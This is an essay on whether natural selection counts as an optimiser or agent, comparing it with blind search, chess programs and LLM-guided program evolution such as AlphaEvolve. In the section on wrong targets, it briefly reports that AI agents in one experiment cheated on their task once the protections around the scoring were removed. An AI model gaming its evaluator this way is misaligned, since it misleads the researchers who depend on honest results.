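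On this stricter test, the hawk-dove population looks like the marble, because the advantage of being a dove follows directly from the number of hawks. The moths do somewhat better, because soot can darken the trees whatever colour the moths are, and it takes birds and many generations of breeding for the moths to match the trees again. McShea and Babcock hold that goal-directed systems generally get their direction from something larger around them, as a swimming bacterium does from a trail of sugar. For the moths, that would be the trees and the birds.

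If we accept this account, line 4 is true of some lineages in some conditions, and their goals are local, such as matching the bark. The account also answers von Bülow's question about predators and prey, because the wolves and the deer would each have their own goals. But "reliably" is a strong word for what lineages achieve. More than 99% of the species that have ever lived are extinct, many of them because their surroundings changed faster than they could adapt.

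## What an agent has that an optimiser may lack

Someone could accept that natural selection sometimes takes a population to a definite end, as it did with the peppered moths, and still hold that it only optimises and is not an agent. But a farmer who breeds cows for milk relies on the same sorting of inherited differences, and he is certainly an agent. Anyone who denies that natural selection is an agent has to explain what the farmer has that natural selection lacks.

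### Optimisation in bits

An optimisation process reliably brings about outcomes that are high in some ordering, by whatever means. Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) proposes a way to measure the power of such a process. We rank all the possible outcomes by the process's preferences and count how many are at least as good as the one that came about. If there are $N$ outcomes in total and $n$ of them are at least that good, the power in bits is

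$$\log_2 \frac{N}{n}$$

Each extra bit of optimisation power halves the share of possible outcomes that would have done at least as well as the one reached. If that share is one in a million, the process has about 20 bits of power, because $2^{20}$ is 1,048,576.

The 20-bit search finishes with a score of exactly 20 bits, since only one string is perfect. We can also measure its power during a run. A string with 10 wrong bits scores only 0.8, because 59% of all strings are at least as good. When one wrong bit is left, only 21 strings are at least as good, and the score is 15.6. Correcting the first of those 10 bits adds about half a bit to the score, and correcting the last adds 4.4 bits. More of the program's flips fail as it approaches the target, but each success adds more, so its progress stays fairly steady, at between 0.2 and 0.5 bits per trial.

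Yudkowsky's example is a Toyota Corolla. If you rearranged its atoms at random, you would almost never get a car of any kind, so its designers had to hit a tiny target. The Corolla is therefore optimised, though it isn't optimal, since faster and safer cars are possible. This distinction helps those who defend evolution as an agent, because Birch doubted whether selection maximises fitness, and selection can do a great deal of optimising without maximising it.

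The measure ignores the time and resources used. One reader pointed out that this usually makes trying everything the "best" algorithm. Guessing whole 20-bit strings also ends up with 20 bits of power, but takes about a million tries instead of 59. Yudkowsky therefore suggests dividing power by the resources used, and describes intelligence as efficient optimisation. In 2002 he had defined it by the use of an internal model. By the efficiency standard, he calls evolution stupid because engineers need far less time and material than an ecosystem of millions of species, even though no engineer can yet build a butterfly.

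We also can't calculate optimisation power without an ordering of outcomes, and some evolving populations don't have one. If one version of a gene beats a second, the second beats a third and the third beats the first, Yudkowsky says we can't interpret the system as optimising while it cycles. A reader objected that a prisoner whose jailer offers him food, water or a book every few hours also varies his choices without being irrational. But the prisoner gets something from each choice, whereas a lizard population that cycles through three throat colours just returns to the mix it started with.

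Even when the ordering is clear, high optimisation power doesn't make something an agent. Suppose a basin has an area of one square metre, and lower places in it rank higher. A marble that settles in the lowest square millimetre has hit a target of one in a million, so it has as much power as the 20-bit search. Yudkowsky would reply that calling something an optimiser is useful only if its goal helps us predict it, and that we can predict the marble without giving it a goal. He would then be adding a second test to the number of bits, and only that test excludes the marble.

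### Outward behaviour and inner workings

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) defines an optimising system without mentioning preferences. Such a system tends to move towards a small set of target states from anywhere in a much larger set of starting states, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it on the way. This is close to Nagel's persistence and plasticity. A population of hawks and doves that returns to a half-and-half mixture qualifies, and so does a ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley. Flint's definition doesn't require dividing the system into a part that optimises and a part being optimised. This suits evolution, because the wolves are both the candidates and the source of new ones.

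Flint separates the ball from more interesting cases partly by how easily someone could give the system a new target. We would have to reshape the valley to make the ball settle elsewhere, but we can send the 20-bit search to a different string by changing a few bits in the computer's memory. The moths are closer to the ball in this respect, since soot had to darken whole woodlands before the population changed direction.

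Abram Demski distinguishes selection from control in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can test a candidate and then discard it, as the route-finding program can with every swap. A control process, such as a guided missile, acts on the world as it runs and can't undo its actions, so a missile that hits the wrong building can't try again. Because a controller can't test its options in the world first, it needs another way to tell which ones are good.

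A chess program both tries out many lines of play in its memory, discarding nearly all of them, and makes moves it cannot take back. It can try out lines this way because it has a model of the game, so a disastrous trial uses only a little computing time.

Natural selection has no such model, and tests every variant on a living animal. It looks like selection in Demski's sense, because it tries many candidates and keeps few. But a wolf cub killed by a bad variant is lost for good, like a missile that misses, and natural selection can't repeat the same winter to see which wolves would have done better.

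In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. This definition concerns internal structure, so outward behaviour can't settle whether something is an optimiser. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because people optimised its design and the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Similarly, a gigantic table with a good reply to every chess position could play exactly like a program that worked the replies out, but only the program would be an optimiser.

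The 20-bit search meets this definition because it stores a score and looks for strings that raise it. Natural selection is a kind of search, in which variants arise and most disappear, but nothing in it represents an objective. On a strict reading, then, evolution isn't an optimiser. Hubinger and colleagues nevertheless use it to illustrate how one optimiser can produce another. Evolution shaped human brains, which search for ways to get what people want, and people often want things other than more children.

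So whether evolution is an optimiser depends on the definition. The 20-bit search is an optimiser on all three definitions, but few people would call it an agent.

### Four meanings of "agent"

In his book on agents and goals, Okasha distinguishes four concepts of an agent. The least demanding covers anything that does something, as opposed to having something happen to it. Okasha borrows an example from the philosopher Fred Dretske. When a rat moves its paw towards a lever, the immediate cause of the movement is inside the rat, but when a scientist lifts the paw, the cause is outside. Cells that divide and hearts that beat are agents in this minimal sense, but Okasha excludes species. Although we say that a species "goes" extinct, extinction happens to it when its members die.

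Natural selection seems to have no better claim to agency than a species does. When a wolf population becomes longer-legged because the short-legged wolves starved, the population hasn't done anything. Abel and colleagues would allow a wider boundary around the system that includes the deer and the winters. The causes of the change would then be inside the system, but very little would be left outside for it to act on.

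The second concept comes from artificial intelligence, where an intelligent agent is anything that senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response. This includes thermostats, plants that grow towards the light and perhaps the moths. The moths count only if we treat the proportion of dark ones as the population's behaviour and the birds that eat them as its senses, which is a rather loose use of both words.

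Economists use a third concept, in which a rational agent makes consistent choices and so behaves as if it were maximising a utility. If each version of a gene has a fixed fitness, selection always favours the same one, and the population's "choices" are consistent. But the lizards' throat colours beat one another in a cycle, and a person whose preferences formed such a cycle would not count as rational in this sense.

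Philosophers of mind usually use the fourth concept, the intentional agent, which acts because of its beliefs, desires and intentions. Okasha thinks that most organisms are not intentional agents. A bacterium swims towards oxygen, but not because it believes that the oxygen is there. Natural selection would also need beliefs to be an agent of this kind, and Daniel Dennett came close to saying that it has some.

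### Reasons that nobody thought of

Some ground-nesting birds act as if they have a broken wing when a predator comes near. The predator follows the bird away from the nest. Von Bülow quotes a 1983 passage in which Dennett spells out the reasoning that would justify this from the bird's point of view: the predator will soon find my chicks unless I distract it. It would follow me if it thought it had a good chance of catching me, and it would think so if I seemed unable to fly. So I should pretend to have a broken wing.

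Dennett doesn't believe that any bird reasons like this. But the behaviour evolved because it deceives predators, so the reasoning correctly explains why birds do it. Dennett asks who recognised the reason if no bird did, and answers that it was Mother Nature, "That is to say: nobody." He calls such a reason a free-floating rationale. He also claims that natural selection can favour a design for one reason rather than another without representing the reasons or the choice.

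We can give that last claim a plain meaning. If predators took no interest in injured prey, feigning injury would not have protected any chicks, so it could not have spread by protecting them. If it had spread because it attracted mates, we would expect birds to do it during courtship, whether or not a predator was near. Which behaviours evolve depends on their effects, so it makes sense to ask which effect explains this one.

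Dennett's further motive concerned how thoughts come to be about things. Some philosophers hold that a computer's states have meaning only because people give it to them, while human thoughts have meaning in their own right. Dennett replied that our brains were designed too, and get their meaning from the process that designed them. He ultimately traced that meaning back to natural selection, which he described as "a blind and unrepresenting source" of our own powers. Von Bülow agrees that the source is blind, but doesn't see why it needs to have any meaning to pass on. Perhaps human and animal minds were the first things to be about anything. He also points out that if every design required a rational designer, Mother Nature would need one too.

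### Whether Mother Nature can be wrong

Von Bülow's main objection is that Mother Nature's supposed beliefs explain nothing. To support it, he asks whether she could ever be mistaken. To say that she "believes" good eyesight helps the animals in some population survive can only mean that those with better eyesight do survive longer. The belief would be false if they survived longer by accident, for example because lightning kept hitting their rivals. A few animals might survive longer this way, but it is astronomically unlikely that great numbers would over many generations. So we never have to explain a lasting result of selection by saying that she wrongly thought a trait would help, because it is enough to say that the trait helped.

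A driver, by contrast, may brake because he mistakes a shadow for a dog. We can't explain this by saying that there was a dog in the road. We need to cite his belief because it can be false.

Luck matters more in evolution than von Bülow suggests. Even in a large population, most mutations with a small advantage disappear. He allows for errors on a small scale, which he calls false "hunches", and trusts the long run to correct them. But the long run can't correct the loss of a mutation that dies out in its first generation unless that mutation happens to arise again.

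A more interesting objection is that selection can produce traits that look like false beliefs. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which at night used to be the sea. On beaches with street lamps they often crawl inland and die. They make this mistake because crawling towards the light worked on dark beaches, and selection hasn't had time to change the habit. Saying that Mother Nature believed brightness meant water adds nothing to this explanation, so von Bülow's conclusion still holds, although his claim that selection can't go wrong needs some qualification.

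### A simpler stance

Von Bülow doesn't think the physical stance is enough to understand evolution. A physicist could follow every atom in a population of birds and never notice that feigning injury protects their chicks. The design stance, which treats a thing as if someone had made it well for some purpose, seems to him to assume too much. An archaeologist who finds the head of a hammer can infer the shape of the missing handle from the hole, because the parts had to fit together, but nobody can infer one part of natural selection from another like this. Natural selection would also be a poor design, because it is slow and wasteful, doesn't filter out hopeless mutations in advance, and can't deliberately accept a temporary decline to gain a later improvement.

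If natural selection counted as well designed merely because it does what it does, then anything with a regular effect would count as designed to have that effect. There would be no difference between a thing's function and what it regularly does.

His alternative is the selection stance, in which we assume only that a process keeps favouring some quality, along with whatever promotes it, and makes progress in the long run. The process needn't want anything or have a purpose. In evolution, the quality is the ability to reproduce better than others in the population. Protecting chicks improves reproduction, luring predators away protects chicks, and looking injured lures predators away. These facts explain the bird's behaviour and are true whether or not anyone notices them.

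The stance applies to more than evolutionary algorithms. Our immune systems produce many different antibodies and make more of the ones that work. An animal repeats rewarded actions and drops punished ones. Von Bülow even suggests that one might see rising entropy this way, though he finds the example rather boring and admits he knows little about the physics.

To understand why the feigned injury works, we still have to consider what the predator wants and what it believes about the bird. Von Bülow accepts this. He applies the intentional stance to the predator, the design or intentional stance to possible kinds of bird, and the selection stance only to the process that selects among those kinds.

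The selection stance works well for the prisoner's dilemma. We look for whichever type reproduces better than the others, and so predict that defectors will take over, even though average fitness falls as they do. The stance works less well for the lizards. At any moment it correctly predicts which throat colour will spread next, but von Bülow's assumption of progress fails because the population has no best type to approach in the long run.

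Von Bülow describes his own arguments as persuasive rather than compelling, and he is unsure whether the selection stance is a stance in Dennett's sense or just an abstract theory of selection. He and Dennett also disagree less than it first appears, since Dennett himself says that "Mother Nature" is nobody, and von Bülow agrees that the reasons behind traits are real. They still disagree about whether seeing those reasons requires the idea of a rational agent. Von Bülow challenges his readers to find a pattern in evolution that someone could see from the intentional stance but not from the selection stance, and neither the broken-wing display nor the turtles provide one.

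### Treating organisms as agents, or selection itself

Biologists can use the language of agents in two ways. In what Okasha calls type 1 agential thinking, they treat an organism as if it had goals. For instance, a biologist might say that a mother rat kills a malformed pup because she doesn't want to waste food on offspring that won't survive. In type 2, they treat natural selection itself as if it had goals, as when they say that it chose the rat's behaviour. Okasha accepts type 1 within limits but distrusts type 2.

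Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, agrees with Okasha. Veit allows that type 2 may help people learn about evolution, but thinks it probably does more harm than good, because it has too often led people to see selection as goal-directed. The philosopher Hannah Rubin defended type 2 in her 2019 review of Okasha's book.

Okasha accepts type 1 because of what he calls unity of purpose. A wolf's legs, lungs and teeth all evolved because they contributed to the same overall goal, so they have "complementary rather than antagonistic functions". Without this unity, he says, we can no longer think of the organism as an agent. Some mice carry a stretch of DNA, the t-haplotype, that gets into more than 90% of a male's sperm instead of the usual half. This lets it spread even though mice with two copies usually die or are sterile. It would be a mistake to ask what a male mouse is trying to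 achieve by producing such sperm, because the DNA benefits at the mouse's expense.

Natural selection does much worse on the same test, because it improves both wolves and the deer they hunt, and keeps both kinds of Gouldian finch. A purpose that covered all of this would have to be something like "favour whatever reproduces best here and now", which only restates how selection works.

A defender of type 2 could argue that we should be allowed to describe natural selection as we describe a farmer who breeds cows for milk. The farmer literally selects the best milkers because he wants more milk, and his herd changes by the same rules as a wild population. Unlike natural selection, though, he can keep a poor milker because he plans to cross her calves with another breed, stop when he has enough milk, or decide next year that he would rather have beef. To predict any of these, we have to know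 what he wants and expects, not only how selection works. Someone who imagines nature as a farmer is likely to make the kind of error that worries Veit, and expect nature to do similar things, such as preserving a useless organ because it will be useful later.

Some biologists want a stronger foundation for type 1 than Okasha gives it. According to Veit, the evolutionary biologist Andy Gardner holds that Fisher's fundamental theorem identifies the organism as the agent and the maximisation of its fitness as its agenda. Veit quotes Okasha's answer, from *Reply to Dennett, Gardner and Rubin* (2019), that Gardner is guilty of reading his own agenda into Fisher. Okasha seems to have the stronger argument, because the theorem is about changes in mean fitness and doesn't include the idea that the animal is trying to achieve something.

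Others go further and claim that organisms really are agents, in a way that biologists can't explain through physiology, development or natural selection. *Biological agency*, a critique of this movement, calls the idea theoretically unsound and unsupported by current biology. The criticism doesn't affect Okasha's type 1, which requires only that biologists find it useful to think of organisms as if they were agents. But it is a reason to be wary of arguing that evolution isn't an agent because it lacks some special ingredient that organisms have.

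### A stake in its own survival

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) think that agents have something optimisers may lack, and that we can describe it in terms of physics and chemistry. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from experience to collect as much reward as possible. An engineer decides what earns a reward, so Hamidi and Deacon regard the program's goals as borrowed from the engineer. An animal's rewards depend on what its body needs, such as water or a certain temperature, and people usually explain those needs by evolution. But Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution can't be the ultimate source of agency, because it can't begin until something already maintains and reproduces itself.

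They also deny outright that evolution could be an agent. They argue that it can't be one because it isn't directed at any end. This assumes the point at issue, so it won't convince anyone who thinks that a moth population has the local goal of matching the bark. Their account of what an agent is provides a better argument.

Hamidi and Deacon start from the fact that everything tends to run down. A candle flame keeps its shape for a while, but only by burning the wax it depends on. A bacterium also uses up fuel, but it spends some of the energy on rebuilding itself. To show how something like this could begin, they describe a simple virus-like particle. Inside it, molecules speed up the reactions that produce one another, and these reactions also produce material that assembles into a container. The container keeps the molecules together so that the reactions can continue, and if it breaks,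 the molecules can build it again. Such a particle can succeed or fail at staying in existence, even if no observer has assigned it a goal. Hamidi and Deacon consider this the minimum for agency, though they admit that it falls far short of an account of human agency.

A wolf passes this test, but the 20-bit search fails because nothing in the program acts to restart it after a crash. Natural selection also fails, because it has no equivalent of the container and does nothing to keep itself going. It depends on wolves that maintain themselves, and it can make a population less likely to survive. When defectors took over, average fitness fell to 1, and with slightly lower payoffs the population would have died out.

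The test seems to measure something other than rationality. A chess program that looks many moves ahead fails it, while a chemical particle that can't choose anything passes. People sometimes give up their lives for a cause, and nobody thinks they stop being agents when they do. Hamidi and Deacon have identified something that living things share and most machines lack, but a critic could say that it is life rather than rationality.

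They also show that even a clear case of an agent can fail the economists' test. Suppose a bird wants as much food as possible, provided that its daily risk of death doesn't exceed 5% on average. An open field yields 10 units of food at a risk of 8%, and a hedge yields 4 units at 4%. The field is too dangerous, so the bird chooses the hedge. Now suppose it has to spend half its days, chosen at random, in a hole with no food and no risk. If it uses the field on the other days, it averages 5 units at 4%. If it uses the hedge, it averages 2 units at 2%. Both risks are now below 5%, so it should choose the field. The same change to both options has reversed its preference, which breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions. The numbers are invented, but as Hamidi and Deacon point out, any goal with a limit on average risk can have this effect, and living things have many such limits.

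The bird isn't being foolish, so breaking those conditions can't be enough to disqualify an agent. That defeats one quick argument against counting evolution as a rational agent. Hamidi and Deacon add that evolution has no complete ranking of its products either, since there is no fact about whether grass or grasshoppers are better. But a person may be unable to rank justice and mercy, so an incomplete ranking doesn't by itself disqualify evolution. Evolution's lack of any plan or model is a stronger objection.

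### Six criteria

These disputes suggest six things to look for in an agent. It should have a goal, respond to evidence, contain a model of its surroundings, look ahead, change its means when circumstances change, and have a single overall purpose. The table applies these criteria to four systems. The chess program in the table searches through future moves, as Deep Blue did when it beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

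| | Natural selection | 20-bit search | Gradient descent | Chess program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Local and changeable at best | A higher score, set by the programmer | A lower error, set by the programmer | To win, set by the programmer |
| Sensitivity to evidence | Yes, through births and deaths | Yes, one comparison per trial | Yes, through the slope of the error | Yes, it reads the board after every move |
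| Internal model | No, though genes carry traces of past conditions | No | No, though the network it trains may have one | Yes, of the board and the rules |
| Foresight | No | No | No, only the slope at the current point | Yes, as far as it searches |
| Flexible means | Partly, since different lineages reach similar ends by different routes | Partly, since it keeps whichever flips the string needs | Partly, since its path depends on where it starts | Yes, it looks for a new plan if the old one fails |
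| Unity of purpose | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The hardest criterion to judge is flexible means. The 20-bit search makes different corrections to different strings, but it always finds them by the same rule. In a sense the chess program also follows one rule, but it compares several ways to reach the same end before choosing one. It can do this only because it has a model and can look ahead. The three criteria are therefore not independent, and the chess program's clear successes in those three rows partly reflect a single ability.

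Gradient descent has a goal, responds to evidence and has a single purpose, yet few people would call it an agent. If they are right, those three things aren't enough, and the most obvious missing ability is comparing possible futures. The chess program can do that, but Hamidi and Deacon would say it still isn't an agent, because winning matters to its programmers and not to it. Natural selection can't compare futures, and it also lacks the single purpose that a programmer gave the 20-bit search that imitates it. On these criteria, natural selection has a weaker claim to be an agent than the search does.

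## Search in which a reasoning system proposes the variants

Programmers can now supply some of what blind search lacks by replacing random mutation with a language model, a program trained on text to write and explain computer code. Each trial can then come with a written reason, so we can check whether steps that look sensible succeed more often than others.

### How AlphaEvolve works

The best-known search of this kind is Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which improves computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how it works. The user supplies a first program, which can be crude, and an evaluation function that scores any program. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

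1. It puts an earlier program into a prompt, along with a few others as inspiration and their scores, and a language model proposes a change to the code.
2. It runs the changed program and scores it, often with easy tests first so that hopeless candidates don't use up much computing time.
3. It records the new program and its score in a database.
4. It selects the next program to change, favouring good ones but keeping some variety.

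In one illustration, the program to improve is a network that classifies images. The model proposes increasing the network's three blocks of layers to six, on the grounds that a larger network could learn more complex features. An experienced engineer could approve of this proposal before seeing the score.

These proposals aren't blind, because a change is more likely to be proposed if it would be useful. *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators* (2026) calls them "learned proposal operators". AlphaEvolve also stores earlier results, which the 20-bit search does not do.

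Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of them and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. Some of its changes in the matrix multiplication work added random noise to the program, and the reason given in the code comments was that this would help exploration. So a search can produce a program that takes random steps even when a reasoning system proposes the variants.

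### Fixed procedures and agents

*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways to run such a search. In procedure-based evolution, a fixed loop like AlphaEvolve's determines which candidate to change and how to use the results. In agent-based evolution, a general-purpose AI agent reads the results, investigates failures, writes its own tools and decides what to try next.

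In one comparison of coding agents with fixed-loop search, each run lasted at most 100 rounds, and the best of three runs counted. One task was to minimise the number of processor cycles a program took. Two coding agents got it down to 1,667 and 1,615 cycles. OpenEvolve, an open-source system with a fixed loop, reached 2,464 and 2,411 with the same two language models. When the task was to pack 26 circles into a square, the agents had almost no advantage.

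The fixed loops tended to level off once their way of choosing and changing candidates stopped working. The agents could change their approach, but often stopped searching early. One found its best cycle count in round 4 and never improved on it. Zhang and colleagues got a better count, 1,138 cycles, by having a second agent periodically revise the first one's instructions and tools. These samples are small, but they suggest that the ability to change approach helps when something keeps the search going.

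### Reasoned proposals against random ones

A proposer that knows something about the problem should need fewer trials. If the proposer in the 20-bit search picked a bit that needed flipping 60% of the time, however few were left, the search would take about 17 trials instead of 59. But if each proposal took more than three and a half times as much computation as a random flip, the blind search would still use less computation overall. A language model uses a good deal of computation for every proposal, while a random mutation needs almost none. An "equal budget" can therefore mean equal numbers of trials or equal amounts of computation, and the two can favour different methods.

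Researchers have made few such comparisons. *Lineage Is Memory* (2026) cites an audit of 27 self-improving systems for recommendation and ranking. The developers had not compared any of these systems with a random search on an equal budget.

*EvoMO-SR* (2026) describes a program that looks for formulas to fit data, using a language model to change them. Accuracy fell when its developers replaced the language model's changes with random ones, which swap part of a formula for a randomly generated part. They tested this on two datasets with five runs each.

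Other experiments keep the language model and vary the search around it. *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (2026) gave every method 64 proposals per run, over ten runs, to write programs that manage a mobile network. Repeatedly asking the model for new programs without feedback brought little improvement after the first few attempts. Evolution started with 16 attempts, followed by 12 rounds of four changes, and its results kept improving, so selection was useful there even with a knowledgeable proposer.

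This may not hold at other budgets. In *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues tested three search strategies on five tasks and found that their ranking changed with the budget. On one task, the same strategy ranked worst with one starting program and best with forty. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) reports that on mathematical problems, simple and complex methods do about equally well if they search the same space of programs, and that the user's choice of that space affects the results far more than the choice of method.

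### Whether the stated reason does any work

A language model can give a good reason for a change even if that isn't why it proposed the change. In the AlphaEvolve illustration, the explanation comes before the code, so it could have influenced the code, but the model might have proposed the same change without it. Someone could test this by altering the explanation and seeing whether the code changes.

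The closest evidence comes from *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026), which tested whether reasons improve the results. Smith built a system that had to state a hypothesis, predict a score, write the code, test it and explain any difference from the prediction. The system's program for finding patterns in DNA scored 0.842, compared with 0.803 for a standard tool and 0.5 for guessing.

Smith then removed parts of the procedure, following a preregistered plan. He compared ten versions with a baseline that asked the same model for many separate answers and kept the best. Seven of the ten did no better than the baseline. The full procedure did worse and used seven to eight times as much text. The best version was a loop that gave the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt.

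Smith calls the steps "essentially theater" as far as the score is concerned, but says they did affect which candidates appeared. The stated hypotheses may therefore have influenced the proposals without improving them. This is one researcher's study of mainly one kind of problem, and it can't establish what caused any particular proposal. It also doesn't show that random mutation would have done as well, because the separate answers came from a model that already had extensive knowledge of programming.

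If explicit reasoning accounted for most of the search's success, we might also expect stronger models to search better. Novikov and colleagues found this in AlphaEvolve, but *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) finds that smaller models sometimes beat larger ones because they are better at making steady small improvements. A model may also have tendencies that its explanations leave out. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) points out that when a search settles on one kind of program, selection makes it hard to tell whether the problem favours that kind or the model just tends to write it.

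### Three kinds of evolution in one model

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares natural selection with more deliberate search mathematically. To illustrate its abstract model, we can picture birds that nest on either high or low ground. In a wet year only the high nests produce young, and in a dry year only the low ones do. Let $p$ be the chance of a wet year and $f$ the share of a lineage that nests high. A lineage that always nested high would die out in the first dry year. In the long run, a lineage grows fastest if $f = p$.

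Lo and Zhao measure how badly a lineage is doing by its growth regret, the average logarithmic growth that it loses per generation compared with the best behaviour:

$$R_p(f) = p \ln\frac{p}{f} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-f}$$

Now suppose the chance of a wet year rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One bird in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already nests high 60% of the time, and the rest still do so 40% of the time. The population can adapt in three ways:

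- In Darwinian evolution, neither lineage changes its behaviour, and the better one gradually takes over.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the other birds also learn, and their young inherit what they learnt. In the main example, this closes 10% of the gap to the best behaviour in each generation.
- In agent-directed evolution, they also generate variants of their behaviour. Each variant closes a random share of the gap, up to half of it here. An evaluator picks the best variant, and learning then closes 10% of what remains.

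In simulations, regret fell to 1% of its initial value in about 145 generations in the Darwinian case, 22 in the Lamarckian case and 6.2 in the agent-directed case with one variant per generation. The agent-directed case took 3.9 generations with ten variants per generation.

These figures don't measure the value of reasoning. Lo and Zhao assume that every variant moves towards the target, so the agent never makes a bad proposal. Their Darwinian case has no mutation, so the population can adapt only because a few birds already have the right behaviour.

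The agent also decides how many variants to generate, which natural selection can't do. If each variant takes 5% as much effort as a generation's learning, generating five minimises the total effort in this example. If each variant can close at most a fifth of the gap, the best number falls to three. The agent can work this out because the model specifies all the relevant numbers, so it avoids Mongin's regress about how much effort to spend on deciding.

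### Heading for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao then suppose that the evaluator is wrong about the best behaviour. Search and learning both move towards the evaluator's target, but the weather still determines which birds have young.

Let the true best share be 60% as before, and let the evaluator's target be 80%. If the agent generates one variant per generation and every random draw takes its average value, the agent closes 32.5% of the gap to 80% each time. The formula for regret then gives:

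| Generation | Share nesting high | Regret by the evaluator's target | True regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 0.335 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 53% | 0.159 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.077 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 68% | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 74% | 0.009 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 79% | 0.0002 | 0.095 |

The agent's behaviour is almost exactly right in the second generation, then drifts away from that point. It improves every time by the evaluator's measure, but it ends up worse than it began, with a true regret approaching 0.105. Using ten variants per generation would only take it to 79% in about half the time.

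Natural selection can still correct the population, because the rare lineage that nests high 60% of the time keeps reproducing faster. Once the agent has settled at 80%, the logarithm of the ratio of the rare lineage's size to that of the agent's lineage rises by an average of 0.105 per generation. Starting from one bird in 10,000, the rare lineage makes up half the population after about 94 generations. If the evaluator's target were 61% instead, this would take more than 40,000 generations, because such a small error barely slows the growth of the agent's lineage.

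This rescue assumes that the population is very large and that the correct lineage exists from the start and keeps its behaviour. If there were no such birds and no mutation, the error would last forever. Even when the rescue works, the agent never learns that it was wrong. Its descendants shrink to a negligible share of the population.

Wrong targets are common in practice. In *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search*, Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues (2026) used a language model to look for codes that protect quantum computers from errors. Their search first converged on codes that could hold a lot of information but couldn't usefully correct errors. A standard method of estimating a code's strength missed the flaw even after 1.5 million trials, but an exact calculation found it in less than a second. When Zhang and colleagues removed the protections around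 the scoring in their experiment, two of three runs cheated on the task. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which goals and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

### What an observer would approve

An observer who knew only the evaluator's target would approve of every generation in the table, but would find it much harder to approve of natural selection. Once the agent's lineage nests high 80% of the time, the correct lineage's odds against it fall by a quarter in each wet year and double in each dry year. Three years in five are wet, so its odds fall in most years, but it eventually wins because the dry-year gains outweigh the losses.

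This doesn't refute line 1 of the objection, which requires sensible steps for being a rational agent, not for succeeding. But it means we can't use an observer's approval to predict whether a search will reach its true objective. We also have to specify in line 1 which goal the observer has in mind, because if she knew that the true target was 60%, she would start objecting in the third generation.

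Reasoned search is arguably still more rational than natural selection because it uses more of the available information. AlphaEvolve can draw on past programs, their scores and the relevant literature, while natural selection responds only to births and deaths. If "rational" means "justified by the information at hand", this seems right. Natural selection avoids the evaluator's mistake only because it has no evaluator, so avoiding it doesn't show good judgement.

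The same standard also counts against the agent in the model, because it ignores the weather. A bird that kept a record for fifty years would typically count about thirty wet years. If the evaluator's 80% were the true chance of a wet year, the chance of counting thirty or fewer would be only about one in 1,000. With one generation a year, a reasoner that checked its target against the record could therefore find the error well before natural selection corrected it.
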